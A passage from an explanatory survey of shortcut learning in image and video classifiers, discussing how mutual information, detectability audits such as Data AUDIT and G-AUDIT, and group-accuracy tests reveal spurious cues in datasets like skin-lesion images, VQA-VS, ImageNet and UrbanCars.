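| Kitchens, existing | 65.5% | 49.6% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 42.7% | 21.6% |
| Kitchens, RCORE | 66.2% | 54.3% | 54.4% | 49.9% | 39.7% | 28.4% |

With the existing method, new verb-object pairs reduced verb recognition more than object recognition in the kitchen videos, as expected if the model uses the object to guess the verb. In the other dataset, object recognition fell slightly more. A model can also use the verb to guess the object, and the new pairs may simply be harder to recognise.

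RCORE improved recognition of new pairs on both datasets but slightly reduced it on training pairs. The trade-off in the kitchen videos was larger with a stronger network designed for video. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 37.3% on new pairs and fell from 47.3% to 41.0% on training pairs. Some loss is expected, because the association between verbs and objects is useful whenever the test clips share it.

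### Questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as "What color is the banana?" The answer is the task label, and a model may be able to guess it from the objects in the picture without properly using the question. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built a benchmark called VQA-VS to test for nine shortcuts of this general kind. One of them is based on a single "key object" in each picture, which they chose from 81 kinds. They constructed its test set as follows:

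1. For each picture, compute the pointwise mutual information between the correct answer and every kind of object in the picture. The object with the highest value is the key object.
2. Group the questions in an ordinary test set by key object.
3. Compute the entropy of the answers in each group and divide it by its maximum. Call the group imbalanced if the result is below 0.9.
4. From the imbalanced groups, collect the questions whose answers are rare for that key object.

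In one example, the question is about the material of a wall behind a bed, and the key object is a chair. A model using the shortcut might answer with the usual material of chairs.

The procedure classed 79 of the 81 groups as imbalanced and produced a test set of 38,423 questions. Si and colleagues tested models that are now mainly of historical interest. The best, LXMERT from 2019, answered 72.2% of the ordinary test questions correctly but only 37.7% of those in the key-object set. A simpler model, UpDn, scored 65.2% on the ordinary questions and 33.4% on the key-object set.

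These drops don't measure how much the models relied on objects, because the test set consists of rare answers. Rare answers are harder for any model because the training set has fewer examples of them. Si and colleagues could have estimated the effect of rarity by assigning key objects at random, building a test set in the same way and measuring how far accuracy fell.

The same control would help in interpreting the 79 imbalanced groups, because the threshold detects uneven answers whether or not they depend on the key object. Suppose half of all answers are "yes" or "no", in equal numbers, and the rest are spread evenly over 1,000 other answers. The normalised entropy is then 0.65, well below the threshold, even if the answers have nothing to do with the objects.

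Using the correct answer to choose the key object causes another problem. Suppose a dataset has 12,000 pictures, each with a yes-or-no question. Of these, 10,000 show a cat and a dog, 1,000 show only a cat and 1,000 only a dog. The answer is "yes" for 50% of the pictures with both animals, 51% of the cat-only pictures and 49% of the dog-only pictures, so knowing which animals are present barely helps in guessing the answer.

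But "yes" is now very slightly associated with cats and "no" with dogs. In the pictures with both animals, the procedure therefore chooses the cat as the key object whenever the answer is "yes" and the dog whenever it is "no". The key object then predicts the answer 92% of the time and has 0.59 bits of mutual information with it. No model could use this as a shortcut, because finding the key object requires knowing the answer. Mutual information computed from such labels can be far too high, so the attribute label should come from the picture alone.

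The nine shortcuts also overlap. About half of the questions in the key-object set are in the question-type set too, meaning that their answers are also rare for questions that begin the same way ("what color", for instance). A low score on the key-object set could therefore reflect a shortcut based on the question.

Si and colleagues also varied the share of training questions whose answers were common for their group, while keeping the size of the training set fixed. As that share rose, UpDn became much less accurate on the rare answers for all nine shortcuts. Accuracy on the common answers levelled off when they made up only 30% of the training data. The mix of training questions therefore affects the errors, but changing the mix alters both how often each answer appears in training and how strongly answers depend on objects.

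An earlier benchmark, VQA-CP v2, tested only the link between question type and answer. For each question type, answers that are common in its training set are rare in its test set, and vice versa. LMH, a method that gives less weight to training questions that can be answered from their type alone, raised UpDn's accuracy on that benchmark from 41.6% to 52.0%. On the key-object set, it made almost no difference (33.4% and 33.7%), and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 65.2% to 56.9%.

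Si and colleagues argue that methods like LMH did well on VQA-CP v2 partly because their designers knew that the test set reversed the training pattern. If most training answers to a question type were "no", a method could score higher by favouring "yes".

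## Whether images reveal the attribute and how much a model can lose

Mutual information between two label sets measures how much a model could gain from knowing the attribute. But the model receives only the photograph, so it can use the attribute only if the photograph reveals it. In the wood-and-metal dataset, each photograph's file name determines its material, but no classifier could work out the file name from the pixels.

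*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) measures an attribute's *utility*, which is the mutual information between the attribute label and the task label, and its *detectability*, which is how well a model can predict the attribute from the image. An attribute is most likely to become a shortcut when both are high.

Object type is usually easy to detect, because people mostly take photographs to show an object. In Panda and colleagues' study of emotional images, it was certain to be detectable because a network had produced the object labels from the images. It is harder to judge by intuition whether images reveal attributes such as the camera, the clinic or the patient's background. Pavlak and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks accurately predicted patients' race from medical images that nobody expected to contain this information. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) also lists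 demographic attributes among what researchers have recovered from networks' internal representations of radiology images.

### A camera that leaves no trace

Pavlak and colleagues start with the obvious way to measure detectability, which is to train a network to predict the attribute and see how often it is right. They divide the images into parts, usually three, train a network on all but one part, and use it to predict the attribute in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every image in the dataset a prediction, written Â, from a network that did not train on that image.

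But high accuracy doesn't prove that the attribute is visible. Suppose two cameras that produce identical pictures took the 400 photographs of wood and metal. Camera 1 took 160 of the 200 wooden objects and 40 of the 200 metal ones, and camera 2 took the rest. A network trained to predict the camera can still learn to recognise the material and answer "camera 1" for wood and "camera 2" for metal. It would be right for 320 of the 400 photographs, or 80%, and its predictions would have 0.28 bits of mutual information with the real camera labels.

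*Conditional mutual information* removes this effect. It measures how much the prediction reveals about the attribute for someone who already knows the task label:

I(A;Â|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y).

The conditional mutual information is the average of the mutual information between A and Â within each task label, weighted by the label's share of the images. In the example, the network gives the same answer for every wooden object and the same answer for every metal one, so within each material its answers contain no information about the camera, and the conditional mutual information is zero. If the cameras left an obvious mark on the images and the network identified the camera correctly for all 400, it would be 0.72 bits, the entropy of an 80–20 split.

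A quick check is also possible without conditioning. If an image reveals nothing about the attribute beyond what the task label does, the predictions can't have more mutual information with the attribute than the task label has. In the invisible-camera case, the predictions are exactly at this limit, because they share 0.28 bits with the camera and so does the material. A network whose predictions clearly exceeded 0.28 bits would have to be detecting the camera through something other than the material.

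Conditional mutual information can't measure detectability when the confounding is worst. Suppose camera 1 took every picture of a wooden object and camera 2 every picture of a metal one. The material then determines the camera, so the conditional mutual information is zero however different the two cameras' pictures look. More generally, it can't exceed H(A|Y), which equals H(A) minus the utility. A developer with such a dataset would have to test detectability on other photographs, for example by checking whether a network can tell the cameras apart when both have photographed the same objects.

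### Tests on skin lesions

Pavlak and colleagues tested their method on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions from two sites. They removed repeat images of the same lesion, which left 7,387 images. The main task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. It is the same score reported earlier for chest X-rays and retinal scans, written here as a fraction instead of a percentage.

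In one experiment, researchers left the images unchanged and randomly assigned labels for a nonexistent artifact. They made the artifact label more common among malignant lesions in some versions than in others. When the link with malignancy was reasonably strong, networks predicted the label well above chance by using the diagnosis, like the network in the camera example. The 95% confidence interval for the conditional mutual information correctly included zero in every version.

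The researchers also used a permutation test to decide whether a value was above chance. The test shuffled attribute labels among similar cases, which preserves the link between the attribute and the diagnosis. They counted an attribute as visible if its conditional mutual information was above the 95th percentile of the values from the shuffled labels.

A method that never detected anything would also have passed the test with the nonexistent artifact. The next experiment therefore added random noise unrelated to the diagnosis, at strengths ranging down to levels people can't see. Because the diagnosis couldn't help predict the noise, the AUC for predicting it was a fair measure of how detectable it was. Conditional mutual information is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

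| Strength of noise (standard deviation) | AUC for detecting it | Conditional MI | Percentile among shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.997 to 1.0 | 100th |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 100th |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.050 | 100th |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | −0.0004 | 9th |
| None | 0.52 | −0.00005 | 60th |

The measure agreed with the AUC at every strength. Even small values deserve attention. In the row for 0.01, the conditional mutual information was only 0.05, but the network could distinguish a noisy image from a clean one in 71% of pairs.

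### Planted artifacts and lost performance

The other experiments tested whether utility and detectability predict harm to a model trained on the main task. In one, the researchers compressed 1,000 images heavily enough to leave visible traces and made the compressed images increasingly likely to be malignant. They tested the models on a worst-case set in which all of the benign images and none of the malignant ones were compressed. As utility rose, the AUC quickly fell below 0.5, meaning the models ranked benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not.

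They also tested 36 combinations of artifact type and utility level. For each one, they compared a model's AUC on images with the same pattern as the training set and on the worst-case set. The permutation test classified the artifact as visible in 32 combinations. The other four all used very light compression, and the AUC of those models was almost the same on both test sets (an average difference of 0.0003). So either the networks could not detect the light compression, or they could but it barely affected their AUC.

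Models lost more AUC when the artifact had higher utility. Among artifacts with the same utility, those that were easier to detect caused larger losses. Pavlak and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between detectability and AUC loss of 0.72 to 0.80 at each of the five utility levels above zero. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 86% to 90% of pairs of results at the same level, the result with higher detectability has the greater loss.

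Comparing detectability across levels of utility is less reliable, because the same artifacts had lower conditional mutual information when utility was higher. Some drop is expected, since conditional mutual information cannot exceed H(A|Y), which falls as utility rises. But the researchers adjusted their scores for differences in entropy, so this limit may not fully explain the drop. The network predicting the attribute may itself have taken a shortcut. If it can already predict the artifact well by recognising a malignant lesion, it gains less from learning to detect a faint trace of the artifact.

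These experiments used a fairly small network to predict the attributes and a stronger one for the diagnosis. Pavlak and colleagues regard direct prediction as a strong upper bound on detectability, because a network trained specifically to detect an attribute should do so at least as well as one that learns it as a side effect. That seems reasonable for two similar networks, but a low score from a small network doesn't prove that the image lacks the information, since a better network might detect it. The correlation with lost AUC is reassuring because it held even though the two networks had different designs.

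### Natural attributes

Finally, Pavlak and colleagues applied the method to the attributes that came with the skin-lesion images. All of them were detectable. They left out the patient's age and sex and the lesion's place on the body, which are clinically relevant, and ranked the others in this order of concern:

1. which of the two sources the image came from
2. skin colour, on a standard scale
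3. whether a ruler was visible
4. whether the skin had been marked with gentian violet, a purple dye

The source had higher utility and higher detectability than the other three. The researchers believed they were the first to document this problem in the dataset, which people had used for years.

ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives an example of how knowing the clinic can help predict a diagnosis. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, while the other was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic often placed a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. A model could therefore estimate the risk of cancer from image quality or the presence of a ruler. That would work for new patients at the same two clinics but not for someone photographing a mole with a phone.

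An attribute that ranks low on the list can still be harmful in other datasets. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that had learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives when the markings were present.

### When to condition on the task label

The same research group, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, later extended the method to text and tables and named the new version G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). They first described it in 2025, and ICT&Health reported in July 2026 that the study had appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

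The main change concerns conditioning. Data AUDIT assumes that the task label causes the image's appearance. This is true of skin cancer, which changes how a lesion looks, and of materials, since a chair looks wooden because it is made of wood. In these cases, a network can use the image's information about the label to guess an attribute that isn't visible, and conditioning on the label is the right way to correct for this.

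In other tasks, the input comes first and the label is a consequence. One G-AUDIT task is to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die, using measurements and treatment records. Here the patient's condition affects the outcome, so conditioning on the outcome can create an association where none existed.

Suppose 20% of patients have trauma wounds and 20% have a serious disease, independently of each other. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone with either condition dies and everyone else survives. Across all patients, having the disease doesn't change the probability of having wounds. But among the patients who died, everyone without the disease had wounds, while only 20% of those with the disease did. A model that receives information only about the disease could therefore appear to detect wounds in the patients who died. The mutual information between the two conditions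 is 0, but conditional on whether the patient died, it is 0.21 bits.

Statisticians call a variable with two causes, like death in this example, a *collider*. When the input and the attribute may both affect the task label, G-AUDIT uses the mutual information between the attribute and its predicted value, without conditioning on the task label.

The distinction also matters for the image datasets discussed earlier. If annotators choose the emotion a photograph evokes, the photograph causes the label, but the caption they read beside it may also affect their choice. Conditioning on the emotion could then make the caption seem partly visible in the photograph when it isn't.

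Leaving out the conditioning is also risky when the task label determines the attribute. Suppose a curator puts most of the photographs that annotators labelled "sad" in one folder. The folder leaves no mark on the pictures, but a network could predict it by recognising sadness, just as it could predict the invisible camera by recognising wood. Deciding whether to condition therefore requires knowing how the attribute came to be associated with the label, as well as the direction between image and label.

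### Separate networks for each label

G-AUDIT also conditions on the task label differently from Data AUDIT, which trains one network on images with all task labels and then calculates conditional mutual information from its predictions. G-AUDIT divides the images by task label first and trains a separate network on each group. A network trained only on malignant lesions can't use malignancy to predict the attribute, so it is more likely to learn what the attribute looks like. But each network has fewer images to learn from, especially for a rare diagnosis.

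The researchers then combine the predictions from all the groups and calculate ordinary mutual information between the predictions and the attribute. This can reintroduce the original problem. With the two invisible cameras, a network trained only on wooden objects would do best by always predicting "camera 1", since that camera took 80% of them, and one trained only on metal objects would always predict "camera 2". Neither network has detected any trace of the camera in the images, but their combined predictions again have 0.28 bits of mutual information with the camera.

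It would be safer to calculate mutual information within each task label, as Data AUDIT does, or to balance the attribute within each group during training. But the error can't explain a high detectability score when utility is low, because if the images don't reveal the attribute, predictions of it can't share more information with the attribute than the task label does.

The researchers note that once a dataset has attribute predictions, auditing it for a new task only requires recalculating utility and detectability. This is much less work than auditing every new model. Reusing the predictions works most directly when one network made them for all the images. Networks trained separately for malignant and benign lesions would be conditioned on that label, not on a new one such as whether a lesion needs a biopsy.

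### Year and skin colour

The researchers applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images. The utility and detectability scores are corrected for chance and have a maximum of 1. The year of the image scored 0.052 for utility and 0.862 for detectability, while skin colour scored 0.000 and 0.424, respectively.

The network could usually predict when a close-up of a mole was taken, which few people would expect. The error from combining predictions can't explain this, because it could add only about as much as the utility, 0.052. The Jerusalem Post reports that image height, image width and year had the highest risk. All three probably indicate where an image came from, since clinics use different cameras and contribute images at different times. The researchers resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training, so a network would have had to infer the original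 dimensions from traces such as distortion or loss of detail.

The network could also partly recognise skin colour, but skin colour hardly helps predict the diagnosis in this dataset, so training does little to encourage its use as a shortcut. A model may still work less well for people with dark skin. If dark skin is rare among both malignant and benign lesions, the model may have too few examples to learn from, even when the mutual information between skin colour and diagnosis is zero.

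These results differ from the earlier ranking, in which skin colour came second among the four natural attributes of HAM10000. An audit applies to one dataset and one task, and adding images from other clinics can change the result.

The text experiment shows that the attributes people worry about most may not be the most informative. It involved identifying stigmatising language in medical notes, such as a doctor writing that a patient "claims" to be in pain. Each example contained a possible signal word and the ten words on either side. According to The Jerusalem Post, clinical specialty posed a higher risk than the patient's sex or race in several of the tasks. This is plausible because a few words about a pregnancy or an operation can reveal the specialty, while the same passage may contain no sign of the patient's race.

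### From utility to lost performance

A utility of 0.052 looks too small to matter. It is far below 0.3, the level at which DataEval flags a factor by default. To find out how much damage such a value could do, the G-AUDIT researchers add an attribute of their own to the dataset and measure the effect. For images, it might be a watermark in a fixed position. The procedure works for any task with two labels:

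1. Give every image with one task label the watermark and leave it off the others. Its normalised utility is now 1.
2. Reverse this for a randomly chosen share of the images, always less than half. The larger the share, the lower the utility.
3. Train a model on the main task with these images.
4. Measure its AUC on test images where the watermark follows the same pattern as in training.
5. Measure its AUC again on a reversed test set, where every image has the watermark if its label went without one in step 1, and lacks it otherwise.
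6. Repeat for other levels of utility, recording the drop in AUC each time.

Reversing the watermark on 148 photographs would make it match the material in 63% of the 400, which gives about 0.05 bits of mutual information.

The results form a curve that relates utility to worst-case loss. For the skin-lesion images, the year of the image had a utility of about 0.05, which corresponded to a drop of about 0.2 in AUC. A model with an AUC of 0.9 on ordinary test images would have 0.7 on the reversed set, so it would rank 30% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 10%.

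A simple calculation can show whether such a large drop makes sense. Suppose half of the lesions are malignant, and the watermark appears on 63% of the malignant images and 37% of the benign ones. A model that weighs the watermark correctly multiplies the odds of malignancy by 63/37, or about 1.7, when the watermark is present and divides them by 1.7 when it is absent.

If the watermark follows the training pattern, it favours the malignant image in 40% of random pairs of one malignant and one benign image (0.63 × 0.63), and the benign image in 14% (0.37 × 0.37). In the rest, both images have the watermark or neither does. On the reversed test set, it favours the benign image in every pair, by a factor of 1.7 × 1.7 = 2.9.

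The effect depends on how good the model's other evidence is. The figures below assume that this evidence, expressed as log-odds, is normally distributed within both malignant and benign lesions, with the same variance in each group.

| AUC without the watermark | AUC, same pattern as training | AUC, reversed test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

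A drop of 0.2 is therefore well within the range we should expect, even from a model that gives the watermark no more weight than is justified. Using the watermark raises AUC in ordinary testing by only one or two hundredths, so people would probably not notice that the model relied on it. The loss is also greater when the main task is harder, because the other evidence in the image is then weaker. This fits the results of Müller and Berens, whose models lost far more on chest X-rays than on digits when the confounder was reversed.

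### Why the bound is approximate

The researchers describe the curve as an approximate upper bound on the loss. Most real attributes would probably cause a smaller loss. Networks can detect the watermark perfectly, but they could not always detect the year. The reversed test set is also more extreme than almost anything a model would encounter in use. At a new clinic, the link between year and diagnosis might disappear, but it is unlikely to reverse for every patient.

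But an attribute with the same utility as the watermark can do more damage, because mutual information is an average over all images. Suppose half of the lesions are malignant and a ruler appears in 5% of the images, always beside a malignant lesion. The ruler's mutual information with the diagnosis is 0.05 bits, the same as that of the watermark that matches 63% of the time. The watermark is weak evidence in every image, while the ruler is conclusive in the few images where it appears. A model could therefore learn to treat any lesion beside a ruler as malignant. If every benign lesion in the test set had a ruler and no malignant one did, the AUC could fall almost to zero.

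The watermark in G-AUDIT has only two values and, apart from random variation, matches the label equally often in both classes. It may therefore be a poor model for an attribute with many values, such as the year, if a few of those values are strongly linked to one diagnosis. An auditor could find such values by checking how much each cell of the contingency table contributes to the mutual information. The auditor could then plant a synthetic attribute with the same table as the real one, instead of only the same mutual information.

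A network might learn a difference that affects the whole image, such as colour balance or compression, sooner than a small watermark in one corner, even if the watermark is perfectly visible. Trying several kinds of synthetic attribute would show how much the curve depends on which attribute is used. The curve also depends on the model and the training method, so a developer who changes either should measure it again.

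If year, image height and image width each provide different information about the clinic, a model can combine them, and the loss could exceed the figure for the most informative of the three. One can check for this by treating each combination of values as a single attribute and calculating its utility, but the number of combinations soon grows large enough to need a careful correction for chance.

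## What the check misses and what it cannot decide

A low mutual information score rules out only the tested attribute as a shortcut, and only to the extent that the attribute's labels are accurate and detailed. A high score shows that the attribute could help a model predict the task label, but not that a model uses it or that using it would be a mistake.

### Attributes nobody labelled

Many training images in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. ImageNet has no labels for watermarks, so no contingency table could have revealed the link between the watermark and the class. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reported the watermark as a new shortcut.

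None of the carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark. A standard network recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation pictures. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation picture, the network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across all the models they tested, the average rise was 27 points. The rise was 12 to 16 points for versions of CLIP not trained on ImageNet's labels, probably because the web pictures they learned from also include watermarked cartons.

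The standard network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but this overstates the effect of the shortcut. The average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so most of the lost accuracy probably has another cause, such as the characters covering part of the object. The rise on cartons is better evidence, because covering part of a carton should make it harder to recognise.

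No list of attributes is complete, but looking at the pictures helps find missing ones. If a tenth of the pictures in a class have a watermark, a random sample of 30 from that class will include at least one watermarked picture 96% of the time. This works only for things people notice, and *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) points out that models may use features people cannot see.

### Combinations of attributes

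A network trained on the star-and-moon pictures of Geirhos and colleagues learned a shortcut that a check of one attribute at a time would miss. Stars were at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. Suppose each picture is labeled as left or right, and separately as top or bottom. If all four corners are equally common, half of the pictures on the left show stars, and so do half of those at the top, so each label set has 0 bits of mutual information with the shape. Together, the two label sets determine the shape, so their joint mutual information with it is 1 bit. The relationship is an exclusive-or, meaning that a picture shows a star if exactly one of "left" and "top" is true.

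Treating each pair of attributes as a single attribute would reveal shortcuts that appear only when two attributes are combined, but a dataset with 40 attributes has 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Even if all of them were unrelated to the task, about 39 of the pairs would exceed a 95% cutoff by chance.

Another option is to train a small classifier to predict the task label from all the attribute labels, without the images, and test it on held-out labels. Apart from sampling error, H(Y) minus the classifier's average log loss can't exceed the joint mutual information, so a clearly positive difference shows that the attributes are informative together. A difference near zero is less conclusive, because the classifier may have missed the pattern. For example, a decision tree that always splits on the most informative single attribute can miss a pattern that depends on both position labels, because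 neither is informative alone.

### Coarse labels

Merging object types can hide a dependence completely. If the chairs are merged with the pans and the tables with the forks, each new group contains 100 wooden and 100 metal objects, and the mutual information falls from 0.531 bits to 0. Merging chairs with tables and pans with forks would leave it at 0.531 bits, because the merged types have the same mix of materials.

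The check can miss a shortcut even when the labels are ordinary, because one label can cover several kinds of object. Suppose a developer balances a dataset by photographing 50 wooden chairs and 50 metal ones, but all the wooden ones are dining chairs and all the metal ones are folding chairs. The dataset would pass the check with a score of exactly 0 because the label "chair" gives no information about the material, even though the kind of chair determines it.

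If G is the coarse label and A the finer one, then

I(Y;A) = I(Y;G) + I(Y;A|G).

The last term is the average mutual information within the coarse groups. It is never negative, so coarse labels can only lower the score. Finer labels leave fewer images per label, which raises the score expected by chance. A reasonable compromise is to take a sample of images from each of the most common object types, give them finer labels, and compute the mutual information within each type. For 50 chairs of two kinds, the mutual information with shuffled labels would average only about 0.015 bits, so the pattern of dining and folding chairs would be obvious.

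### Rare classes

Suppose 1% of a dataset's images belong to one class, and a particular watermark appears on all of them and on no other image. A model can identify this class from the watermark alone. Yet the watermark's mutual information with the task label is 0.08 bits, with 0.066 from the images that have the watermark and 0.014 from those that don't. If a watermark identified ImageNet's carton class this reliably, the mutual information would be 0.011 bits out of a possible 9.97.

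The per-class value described earlier solves most of this problem, because it isn't weighted by how common the class is. It would be log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits for the class with 1% of the images and about 10 bits for the cartons. It still needs a comparison with shuffled labels, because the images in a small class can share a background by chance. In a dataset of 400 photographs, a class with 1% of the images has only four. If half of the 400 were taken indoors and half outdoors, there is about a one-in-eight chance that all four have the same background.

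### Errors in the attribute labels

Random labeling mistakes make a dataset look less confounded than it is. If annotators gave one in ten of the wood-and-metal photographs a wrong object type, chosen at random from the other three, the mutual information would fall from 0.531 to about 0.38 bits.

Mistakes that depend on the task label can instead raise the score. Suppose a dataset has 100 chairs and 100 pans, half of each wooden and half metal, so object type and material are independent. A network that labels the objects associates metal with pans, so it labels 20 of the metal chairs as pans and 20 of the wooden pans as chairs. Among the objects labelled as chairs, 70% are now wooden, and the score is 0.12 bits instead of 0. This is a risk whenever a network supplies the object labels, as in the study of emotional images by Panda and colleagues.

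Relabeling a random sample by hand and counting the mistakes separately for each task label reveals both kinds of error. If 20 of 200 photographs are mislabeled, the true error rate is probably between about 6% and 15%.

### Legitimate cues

If the rows of the wood-and-metal table were named "grain", "knots", "shine" and "rust" instead of "chair", "table", "pan" and "fork", with the same counts, the mutual information would still be 0.531 bits. But a model that used these attributes would be doing what its developer wanted. No calculation from the counts can therefore distinguish a shortcut from an attribute the model should use.

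*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in three datasets, none of which consists of still images alone. One pairs film posters with plot descriptions, labelled by genre, and the other two contain audio and video recordings of actors expressing emotions. Each dataset has tags for features such as typography or facial movement, which the researchers sorted into groups using a fixed taxonomy. The tags are marked either "core", meaning relevant to the task, or "spurious". The researchers don't state who assigned or marked the tags.

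Chung and colleagues computed the mutual information between each group of features and the task label, then ranked the groups. Several of the top 20 had more spurious tags than core ones. For film genres, features of the poster's appearance and setting ranked above several mostly core groups. In one of the emotion datasets, visual surface and visual effects ranked above tiny facial movements, which are more closely related to emotion. They concluded that mutual information alone can't separate core features from spurious ones.

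The ranking is less reliable than the conclusion. The researchers didn't compare the scores with shuffled labels, so some groups may rank high partly by chance. The tags may also reflect the annotator more than the films. In a related analysis, the researchers counted the feature groups that appeared in instructions written by language models that had been shown samples of the data. If the ranking used similar counts, a high score for colour could mean only that a language model tends to mention colour when shown a horror poster.

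People can also disagree about which features are spurious. A designer may make a horror poster dark to signal the genre, so colour seems a fair cue for sorting posters, but it is a poor one for testing whether a model understands plots. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. It argues that a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature, and that a model's performance on examples where the two conflict shows which one it relies on.

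The contingency table doesn't show which features the model should use, so the developer has to decide. It can help answer the narrower question of whether the link between object type and material will last. If the two are associated in the same way in photographs from the place where the model will be used, a model that relies on objects to predict material will usually be right there, but it will still fail on exceptions such as a metal chair.

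### Opportunity and use

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow instructions in words, distinguishes the opportunity for a shortcut from its use. The opportunity exists if the mutual information between the instructed task and an irrelevant visual cue is above zero in training. The robot uses the shortcut if it follows the cue instead of the instruction. The study tests for this by swapping the pairings, so that the cue for one task appears with the instruction for another, and counting how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue.

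Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied what makes a network take the opportunity. They used the neural tangent kernel, which gives a number for each pair of images. The number measures how strongly a small training step on one image changes the network's output on the other. If images with the same label influence each other strongly, the network learns that labeling quickly. The researchers call this property availability and define it as

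availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where g lists the labels as +1 or −1 and K is the table of kernel values. The top line adds up the values for all pairs of images, counting pairs with different labels as negative. The bottom line puts the result on a common scale.

In the simplified setting that the theory covers, the network's error splits into directions, and the error along each one shrinks exponentially at its own rate. If it shrinks twice as fast along one direction as along another, the slower direction still has 10% of its error left when the faster one has 1%. In a simple linear network, larger clusters of images provably produce faster directions. Most of the waterbirds in Waterbirds appear on water, so they form a large cluster, and a network should first learn whatever identifies that cluster. The faster directions also keep more influence on the final predictions if the images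 within each cluster vary enough.

The experiments with real networks gave a more complicated picture. First, Lim and colleagues trained a network that had already learned from ImageNet. On the test images, where background and bird are independent, it classified these shares as waterbirds:

| Bird | Background | Classified as waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | Water | 93% |
| Waterbird | Land | 47% |
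| Landbird | Water | 24% |
| Landbird | Land | 1% |

The network had learned a mixture of bird and background. Under the "shortcut label" used to summarise this mixture, only waterbirds on water count as waterbirds. This label had higher availability than the true one and matched slightly more of the test predictions (about 83% against 82%). But the two labels differ only for waterbirds on land, where the network's predictions were almost evenly split, so the one-point difference is weak evidence that the shortcut label describes the network better.

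The researchers then trained a network from scratch on a version with birds 40% smaller. This time they compared the true label with two shortcut labels, the one above and one based on the background alone. The network learned the first shortcut label faster than the true label, but learned the background label more slowly at first. The background label's availability stayed below the true label's throughout, yet the finished network's test predictions were closest to the background label.

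Lim and colleagues explain this by a third shortcut, in which the network began by calling every bird a landbird. That answer is right for 77% of the training images. It also matches the first shortcut label on 78% of them and the background label on 74%, so the background label seemed slow to learn. So neither early learning speed nor availability reliably predicts which shortcut a network will end up using.

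Earlier training can also change which label a network relies on. In a dataset of cats and dogs, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs had dark fur. A network trained from scratch relied on a shortcut label that involved colour. A network of the same design already trained on ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, relied more on the true label. Both networks had the same labels, so no score computed from the labels alone could have predicted the difference.

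*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that networks relied mostly on the object itself when background or colour was weakly correlated with the label, and increasingly on the shortcut as the correlation grew. The order of the training images may matter too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that reliance on a cue depends on how well it predicts the label early in training. A cue that is right for 95% of the images in the first half of training and 55% in the second has the same contingency table, and therefore the same mutual information, as one that is right for 75% throughout.

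### When one shortcut replaces another

How much a model gains from one attribute depends on which others it can use. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study this. Each picture shows a car on a city or country background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time. The object also matches it 95% of the time, independently of the background. The test set has no such links.

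The researchers found that many existing remedies, even those designed specifically to combat shortcuts, reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other. They compared this to the game of Whac-A-Mole.

Mutual information helps explain why blocking one shortcut can make another more useful to a model. If the two types of car are equally common, background and object each have 0.71 bits of mutual information with the type, and together they have 0.88 bits. The object therefore adds only 0.17 bits for a model that already uses the background, but 0.71 bits for a model that can't use the background. A developer who fixes the attribute with the highest score should expect the remaining ones to become more useful, and should test the model for all of them again.

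### Accuracy in each group

The simplest test of a trained model is to measure its accuracy in each cell of the contingency table. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, did this for two network designs trained in the ordinary way. Average accuracy was 96.8% on Waterbirds and 94.7% on UrbanCars, but accuracy on the worst group was 75.8% and 47.7%, respectively. The UrbanCars worst-group figure is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

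These figures depend on the model as well as the dataset. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 45.9% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% and 85.5% in the earlier studies, although the labels and their mutual information were the same.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't show which shortcut caused a model's errors. In UrbanCars, the worst group usually consists of cars whose background and object are both misleading. A model that relies only on the background could score as badly there as one that relies only on the object. Li and colleagues therefore measure three separate drops in accuracy, from the training mix to cars with a misleading background, a misleading object, or both. If a model uses only the background, the first drop is large and the second is almost zero.

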